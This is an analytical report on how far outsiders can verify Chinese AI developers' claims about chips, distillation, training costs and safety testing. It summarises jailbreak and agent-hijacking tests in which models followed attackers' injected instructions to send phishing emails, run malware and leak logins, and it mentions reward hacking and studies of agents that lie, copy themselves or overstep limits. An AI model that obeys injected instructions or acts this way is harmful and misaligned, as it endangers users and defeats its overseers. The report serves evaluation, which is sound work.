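Court cases offer better evidence that restricted chips reach China. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, over twice as many as DeepSeek said it used for V3. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* put the value of banned chips entering China at $1 billion in a few months of 2025. The cases show that a large illegal trade exists, but they rarely identify which AI developer received the chips. In Singapore, for example, press reports connected the prosecution of three men over server shipments with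 DeepSeek, but the men were charged with defrauding the suppliers.

### Taking Huawei's chips apart

Outsiders can check a chip more directly by buying one and opening it. Engineers remove the packaging, photograph the circuits under a microscope and compare the markings and dimensions with those of known products. They can often tell which factory made the chip.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyzes chips, found silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since American restrictions took effect in 2020. A year later TechInsights also found TSMC silicon in the newer 910C, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

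Huawei's denial may have been accurate as worded, because someone else may have placed the order. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Even so, anyone who took Huawei's statement to mean that Ascend chips were entirely Chinese would have been wrong.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave a more modest account in June 2025. He told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind. Ren had reason to play down his products, because a month earlier the US government had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls.

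His remark doesn't look like much of an understatement, though. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference a year later put the gap at about two generations, and one described Huawei's chips to Graylin as "less than H100". Nvidia had moved ahead by then, so the two assessments may be consistent. Ren also argued that Huawei could make up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. Huawei has since shown a system that links up to 8,192 chips. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable approach to training, but thinks it helps much less with the cost of answering users' questions.

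A model that "runs on" Chinese chips may have been trained on Nvidia hardware and then adapted so that customers can use it on Huawei's. In August 2025 DeepSeek said that the number format in its V3.1 model suited a coming generation of Chinese chips. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for the training. Both accounts can be true. In January 2026 Z.ai made a stronger claim, that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware. Outsiders can't confirm this from the model's weights.

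### Accusations of copying

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could also explain DeepSeek's low costs. Developers routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's reasoning to improve V3. The dispute is over whether Chinese companies have distilled American models without permission. If they have, their published training costs leave out research that American companies paid for.

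White House and OpenAI officials first accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models in January 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a more detailed accusation. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

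Anthropic said it identified DeepSeek and Moonshot through technical data attached to the requests, which led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough for the companies to dispute, and Anthropic would have embarrassed itself by inventing them. But it didn't publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accused, and it argued in the same post that its findings strengthened the case for chip controls.

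The numbers grew later in 2026. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. A report in September accused at least seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its figures for four of them, which appear here beside those from February:

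| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |

The number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much a model gained. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Distillation on that scale couldn't have replaced pre-training, but later stages of training use far less data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples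 made from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. By that standard, 13 million exchanges is a lot of material.

That article describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that some distillation is done openly. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for small Qwen models. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

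Most of the accused companies have said little. During *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but had not included those answers on purpose. This is believable, since ChatGPT's answers were widespread online by 2024. The statement doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about DeepSeek's use of Claude.

### Kimi K3 and the case against Moonshot

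The most prominent accusation came from the White House in July 2026, when Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" (The Standard, *US accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic’s Fable*). He did not publish the information, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a commercial reason to support the accusation, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that he wouldn't confirm it.

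The dates limit how much Moonshot could have gained from Fable. Anthropic released Fable in June (Fortune, 2026), and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. DeepSeek needed almost two months to pre-train V3, which has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, so Moonshot had almost certainly begun pre-training K3 before Fable came out. Fable could therefore have influenced only the final stages of K3's training. Moonshot may also have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

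The Decoder found some support for the accusation in K3's test results. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, so a model that learned from Claude's answers might do well at programming and badly at hacking, as K3 did. But Moonshot could have produced the same result by giving hacking little attention in training. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the voting site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance just by learning from American ones.

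In September OpenAI described a campaign, begun on 1 July, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. It linked a core group of the people involved to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone belonged to the same operation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that the material may have helped train K3. Most of it probably came too late for that and is more likely to have helped train a later model, since OpenAI saw a surge of up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's launch. In October The Information reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and the latest DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* notes that the report cited unnamed people and that neither company immediately responded.

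In its September report, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had deceived its own customers by passing about 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same to some people who used its models through other companies' tools. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic didn't know whether Moonshot had informed its customers. If the allegation is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's website could have been testing Claude. Testers who run the downloaded weights, as CAISI does, avoid this problem.

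An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the data rivals could collect by 90% to 99%. If future Chinese models keep pace after American developers have closed off most of this access, distillation was probably less important than the official said.

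### What a similarity test can show

Outsiders who can't see a developer's training data can still check whether its model resembles another. The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but it could have picked that up from the web pages DeepSeek described. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in 2025 that its classifiers attributed 74% of R1's writing samples to OpenAI. Similar style suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because two models can sound alike after training on similar text.

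Some researchers have looked for more direct signs of copying. The Stack reports that a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions implicated Kimi models and GLM-5.2 in using hidden reasoning from American models. The paper at least comes from people who don't compete with Moonshot or Z.ai, and other specialists can examine it.

When two models have open weights, researchers can compare the weights directly. An anonymous group called HonestAGI did this in July 2025, days after Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of the model and compared the pattern across layers with that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group concluded that Huawei had started from Alibaba's model and trained it further.

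Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu on another company's model. It said it had used some open-source code and labelled it as the licences required. Then someone claiming to work on the Pangu team posted an account online. The writer said that some colleagues, under pressure to show results, had relabelled other companies' models as Huawei's, while others had worked honestly to train models on difficult hardware. Nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity.

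The evidence suggests some borrowing but doesn't prove it. A high correlation is weak evidence unless we know how often unrelated models score as highly, and critics argued that the group's method could produce false matches. Huawei's release did include files with Alibaba's copyright notice, but this is consistent with Huawei's explanation about code. The insider's account is detailed and fits the outside analysis, though whoever wrote it could have read that analysis first. Huawei could settle the matter by releasing snapshots from early in the model's training, which would show whether it started from random numbers or from Qwen's.

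Nobody can make this kind of comparison with Claude or GPT, because their weights are secret. For those models, the best evidence is in the American companies' own logs.

### What the accounts show

Before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax both published prospectuses, for which their directors are legally liable.

Z.ai's prospectus shows that it spent about 1.55 billion yuan (roughly $215 million) on computing services for research in 2024. That was about 70% of its research budget and five times its revenue of 312 million yuan. It lost almost 3 billion yuan that year. These accounts only partly support the Beijing government's claim that Z.ai avoided the "brute-force" approach. Z.ai spent far less than its American rivals, about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year, but it spent a great deal for a company of its size.

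MiniMax reported a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025, but much of that came from a rise in the book value of its investors' shares. Without this and similar items, the loss was about $186 million. MiniMax released M1 during those nine months and spent about $180 million on research and development. The $0.53 million it advertised as the cost of M1's reinforcement learning was about 0.3% of that spending.

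## What developers publish about safety and what they leave out

When Chinese developers write about safety, they face little of the legal risk that company directors face over a false figure in a prospectus. They make safety claims in technical reports, launch announcements and model cards, the short descriptions posted beside a download. Anyone can check whether these documents include a test result and whether the test was run on the model being offered.

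SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 Chinese models and found one it could match to the specific model in only 31 cases (*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, October 2026).

### The SemiAnalysis audit

The audit covered nine developers (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai) and ran from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Arab 48 reports that 741 of the models were for products and 116 for research. SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date and licence and whether its weights were available, then searched its documents.

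SemiAnalysis counted a document as a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model. The finding could concern harmful or toxic output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. General claims of safety training or testing didn't count, and a result for one model didn't count for its other sizes and versions.

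| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 include the nine and the 16, which leaves six results with no reported timing. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, perhaps because their documents were ambiguous.

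The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, gives more of the detail. Half of the late results came at least 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. Only four of the nine results available at launch described how safely the model behaved. Tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons appeared in just three documents, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. SemiAnalysis found no leading Chinese text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, The Indian Express reports. (Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.)

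The 3.6% figure is low partly because each size of a model counts as a separate release. Alibaba often releases one model in many sizes, so a thorough safety report on the largest would count as one disclosure among perhaps ten releases. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if each of the 31 results also applied to nine other versions of the same model, they would cover only 310 releases, or 36% of the total. Old or minor models aren't the main reason either, because 93% of the reasoning models, which have lately improved fastest, also had no published results. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank the companies, because the companies name and count their versions differently.

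SemiAnalysis also made clear that companies may have run tests without publishing them, so its count measures how much an outsider can verify. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) and other reports repeat the same count, so they don't independently confirm it. However, any of the nine companies could show that SemiAnalysis had missed a published document by pointing to it.

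The audit has no comparable American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but American companies also release many small and experimental models. Under the same rule, the American share would probably be higher than 3.6% but well below 100%. The audit is evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, but without an American count it can't show how much less they publish than American developers do.

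### What Chinese companies promised

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* records. One was Zhipu, now Z.ai. Four more signed later, including MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, to explain what it would do if a model approached that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk low enough. It also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This last promise is easy to check because it required a public document by a set date.

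None of the three Chinese signatories published a safety framework in time. In December 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, listed twelve companies with published policies of this kind, and none was Chinese. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, states in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, that Z.ai has no published framework. The index doesn't grade MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest evidence for them here is METR's list. 01.AI has a partial excuse, since it stopped training the largest models in early 2025.

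The Seoul text lets companies withhold some details from the public and share them with their own governments instead, if the details are commercially sensitive or publishing them would increase risk. Z.ai may have told Chinese regulators more than it has told the public. But the exception doesn't allow a company to leave the whole framework unpublished.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments sponsored by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is closely tied to CAICT. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models with simulated attacks before release, and protect their data and infrastructure. They also promised to support research on advanced risks and be more open about their safety practices and their models' limits.

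The domestic commitments are harder to check than the Seoul ones because they set no thresholds and no deadline for publishing a framework. A company could keep the promise on testing without showing anyone a result, and readers could confirm that it had done so only if it published the test's date, the version tested and the outcome. The promise of openness is easier to judge, and the record on it is poor. The nine audited developers together published fewer than 12 launch-time results in almost six years.

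In November 2026, companies made a further promise in a self-discipline convention on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It is too early to tell whether they have kept it. Like the earlier pledges, the convention is voluntary, so a company's announcement of support would add almost no evidence that it complies. More useful evidence would be what companies publish about particular agents, such as tests of whether an agent stays within the permissions its user gave it and reports of cases in which it didn't.

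No independent body checks these pledges. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA doesn't test models itself. CAICT does, but it is close to the body that sponsored the domestic commitments.

### Where Chinese developers have disclosed more

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* is the best-known exception to the pattern. The supplement reports R1's results on public and in-house safety tests, in many languages and under jailbreak attack. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as "moderate", about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated the service as much safer with a separate system that screens conversations, but people who download the weights don't get that system.

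The paper included an embarrassing result: attackers could jailbreak R1 at up to three times the rate for comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. A company that only wanted to advertise would have left this out, which makes the safety section more believable. But the paper appeared in September 2025, about eight months after R1 was released.

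*Nature* reported that DeepSeek added details about safety and training data in response to the scientists who reviewed its paper. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* credits the company with clarifying how it acquired V3's training data, but notes that it still didn't separate pages it had collected itself from existing public datasets.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a fuller framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment.

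The laboratory then applied the method to about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages, which the newsletter Import AI described as thorough. It named the models and found that none had crossed a red line. So a Chinese institution has published both thresholds and results, which is more than Z.ai has done. But the framework doesn't replace the ones that Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI promised, because it doesn't commit those companies to stop at any particular point.

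Chinese companies did more on safety in 2026. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes Z.ai's "billion-dollar interpretability bet" and its staged release of GLM-5.3 as two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer. Interpretability is research into how a model produces its answers. A company can easily announce spending and not follow through, but Z.ai is a listed company that has to publish accounts. If the accounts list this research separately, outsiders will be able to see how much of the money it spent.

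Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's account of how it deals with reward hacking in agents. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. A developer can't explain how it fixed reward hacking without admitting that its model did it, so these accounts deserve more weight than a general assurance. A new department is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a company has assigned people to work on safety.

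### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 index allows a rough comparison of these disclosures with those of Western companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The scores are averages on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
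|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies did much worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Z.ai and Alibaba did better than the American company xAI, and the French company Mistral was last. This counts against the claim in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that all of China's frontier developers had worse safety and transparency than "even xAI".

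All three Chinese companies got an F on risk assessment, the part of the index closest to what SemiAnalysis looked for. They also got an F on existential safety, which covers strategies for managing catastrophic risks, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Chinese companies did better on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, while Meta got a D-. The panel called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and praised Alibaba for disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave.

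The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), described a large gap between the top three companies and the rest, but reported that some of the others had recently taken steps that could help close it. By July, only Meta had moved up a grade. Z.ai fell from D to D-, DeepSeek and xAI fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. Seven months later, the panel gave Z.ai an F in that area and described its deference to government guidance as "complete passivity".

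The index isn't a neutral measure of safety. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which Z.ai did and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The reviewers also chose their own weights, so the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. They relied on what companies disclosed, so a careful company that published little would get a low grade.

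### How well Western companies kept similar promises

Western companies also broke the Seoul promise. The twelve companies whose policies METR listed at the end of 2025 had all signed it, so the other eight of the twenty signatories had no listed policy. Three of the eight were Chinese, and the other five included Mistral, IBM and Samsung. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline.

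Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China had published a policy, and none of the three from China had. Three companies picked at random from the twenty would all lack a policy about 5% of the time. That is some evidence of a real difference between Chinese signatories and the others, but it rests on only three companies, one of which had stopped training large models.

A developer that publishes a safety framework may still publish its test results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, while Google said it was keeping the promise. The delay was shorter than the 42-day median for the late Chinese results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the world's leading models, and Google had promised to be open about its testing.

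Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies, none of them Chinese, on promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The researchers broke each of eight commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

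Some of those eleven probably had good security that they preferred not to describe. Like the SemiAnalysis audit, the study can't detect work that a company keeps private. Nobody has scored Chinese companies on the same list, so the 83%, which is a score for keeping eight promises, can't be compared with the 3.6%, which is the share of models with a published result.

Published frameworks can also change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published the original promises. Z.ai has not published a framework, so a similar change in its policy could go unnoticed.

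American companies also face more legal pressure to publish. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models. It applies in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and Z.ai's was $105 million in 2025. Some of the current gap between Chinese and American documents may therefore be due to legal requirements rather than how much the companies care about safety.

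### Three explanations for the missing results

A developer that publishes no safety results may not have tested the model, or may have tested it privately. In either case, it may have had no reason to publish. A company that nobody asks for results also has less reason to run tests.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers privately test for one kind of risk. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must file a safety assessment of more than 100 pages with the CAC, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms and reportedly has to test the model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The CAC has accepted more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. So even where SemiAnalysis found no public result for a model that powers a Chinese chatbot, the company had very likely tested that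 chatbot in some way.

These tests cover a narrow range of dangers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. A model can pass by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and still help someone build a cyberattack. The filing also doesn't prove that the company did the work itself. ChinaTalk's reporter posed as a student start-up and found sellers on Taobao, a shopping site, who offered help with filings.

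There is much less evidence of private testing for cyber and biological dangers. CAICT's safety benchmark includes topics such as "appeal for power", but according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, its update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. CAICT either withheld the results of the other tests or didn't run them that quarter. It invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in June and July 2026, and ChinAI reports that it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. A list of certificates would be useful only if CAICT also named the models that failed and published the questions it had asked them.

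Dated test records would best distinguish these explanations. A company that tested its model before launch could show an auditor its logs within days, including the model version and the time of each run. If it hadn't tested, it would need weeks to produce results, and the logs would be dated after the launch. The 42-day delay that SemiAnalysis measured fits either case, because the developers might have spent that time testing or writing up tests they had already finished.

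In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard the claim that the chip shortage limits safety testing. A developer could support or undercut that claim by publishing how many chip-hours it uses for safety tests and how many people run them. Former employees could say whether anyone had the authority to delay a launch over a bad result.

Developers' responses to requests for safety results can help show whether they publish little because nobody asks. DeepSeek published more about safety when *Nature*'s reviewers asked for it. If large foreign customers bought only models that came with safety results on launch day, and Chinese developers quickly supplied test logs from before the launch, private testing and weak demand would explain most of the current silence. If the developers still had nothing to show, it would be more likely that they hadn't done the tests.

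Current evidence suggests that Chinese developers routinely test their public chatbots for forbidden content and share the results only with the regulator. They seem more likely to do little testing of whether their models help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to face little demand for it, than to hold a large store of unpublished results. This is far from conclusive, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well even though the company had published nothing on the subject. Z.ai has held back the weights of GLM-5.4 for further safety work. When it releases them, which should be soon, readers can check whether it also publishes the findings.

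## Outside safety tests of Chinese models

Most public evidence about how Chinese models handle dangerous requests comes from outsiders, because the developers rarely publish such results. The testers include government bodies, non-profits, university researchers and companies that sell safety services, and their findings can be hard to reconcile. In September 2025 one tester reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests that included a jailbreak. Two months later another reported that a different DeepSeek model resisted 87% of jailbreaks.

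### CAISI's tests, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI, which is part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones by sending them openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

CAISI also tried to hijack agents in a simulation. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

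In its *Nature* paper from the same month, DeepSeek called R1's safety "moderate" and put its jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models, whereas CAISI's figures imply about twelve times. The two results don't strictly conflict, because CAISI tested an updated R1, used different requests and compared it with newer American models such as GPT-5. But anyone who took "moderate" to describe the model without DeepSeek's filters would have overestimated its safety.

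Z.ai had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested it in July 2026, so CAISI had no company claim to check. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It sent them first on their own and then with the jailbreak that worked best on the model out of 30 public ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

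The model behaved differently when CAISI left out the malicious purpose, and never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench. In these tasks, the testers gave GLM-5.2 software tools and up to 300 messages to build a working attack on a known flaw. Security professionals write such attacks to test their own systems, so a developer may have good reason to allow the work. But criminals can also leave out their purpose, so a safeguard that depends on them admitting it gives little protection.

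GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of how willing the model is to answer, but not of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

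GLM-5.2 did better in the hijacking tests. CAISI placed 31 publicly known attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and none took control of the model. GLM-5.2 fell behind the closed American models only when CAISI used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks suited to each model.

Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network. They gave no refusal rate. Moonshot's launch figures had left out hacking, so there was again no claim for the finding to contradict.

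Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent has reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model. Moonshot says it did the same with K3.1 Pro. A refusal test can't detect such a reduction, because a model that agrees to write an exploit and fails gets the same score as one that agrees and succeeds. Testers therefore have to measure ability as well as willingness.

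### DeepSeek's filter and Moonshot's review

CAISI tests the weights, but most people use a chatbot on a developer's website, where the developer can add filters. DeepSeek said in its *Nature* paper that a "risk control system" made its service much safer than the model alone. China Media Project, a research group that mainly studies Chinese media, tested this claim on DeepSeek's website in late 2025. Its researchers used an old, simple jailbreak in English to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the same prompts on ChatGPT.

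This informal check gave no success rate, and it doesn't refute DeepSeek's claim, because a filter can stop most attacks and still let some through. If a filter had an independent 90% chance of blocking each attempt, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). DeepSeek's service may therefore have been much safer than the bare model but still easy to misuse. The researchers needed only about five minutes, whereas some models UK AISI had tested took up to seven hours to jailbreak.

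A more recent test suggests that some Chinese developers have improved. In June 2026, the Singapore safety-testing company Neo Research found that a three-year-old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web. One old jailbreak is an easy test, because developers have had years to train their models against it.

Kimi later failed another outside check. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after AI researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Starting a review takes little effort. A published account of what Moonshot changed, followed by a repeat of the researchers' test, would be more useful evidence.

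Some misuse has also happened outside tests. In October 2026 researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and criminals use American models too. Its finding doesn't show how much the model helped the hackers, but it does show that DeepSeek's safeguards failed to stop some real attackers, unless the hackers had removed the safeguards.

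### A good result for MiniMax

The most favourable outside result for a Chinese model comes from Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells tools for managing AI risks. It sent each model about 300 prompts, a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, and measured how often the response was safe and how often the model resisted a jailbreak. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, reports these results:

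| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 81% | 42% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |

MiniMax did as well as Claude, although Colville had found it the most opaque of the Chinese developers he compared. The Chinese models differ much more from one another than the best of them do from the American models. One Alibaba model resisted 84% of jailbreaks and another resisted 32%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its safety.

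A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that a model never fails. If 200 of the 300 prompts were jailbreak attempts, a model that resisted all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. MiniMax and GPT-4.5 would then differ by only six prompts.

Holistic AI gains if businesses decide that Chinese models are good enough to use but need extra controls, and Kerravala's article ends by recommending the company's platform for this purpose. Mixed results suit that message. But Holistic AI had no obvious reason to favour MiniMax over Moonshot, so the ranking is more believable than the recommendation of its platform. Nobody else has published a repeat of the test on M2.

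### How Chinese agents behave in tests

Safeguard tests measure how a model responds to a user with bad intentions, while other tests examine whether an agent misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or overstepped their limits. The Straits Times ran the report under the title *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

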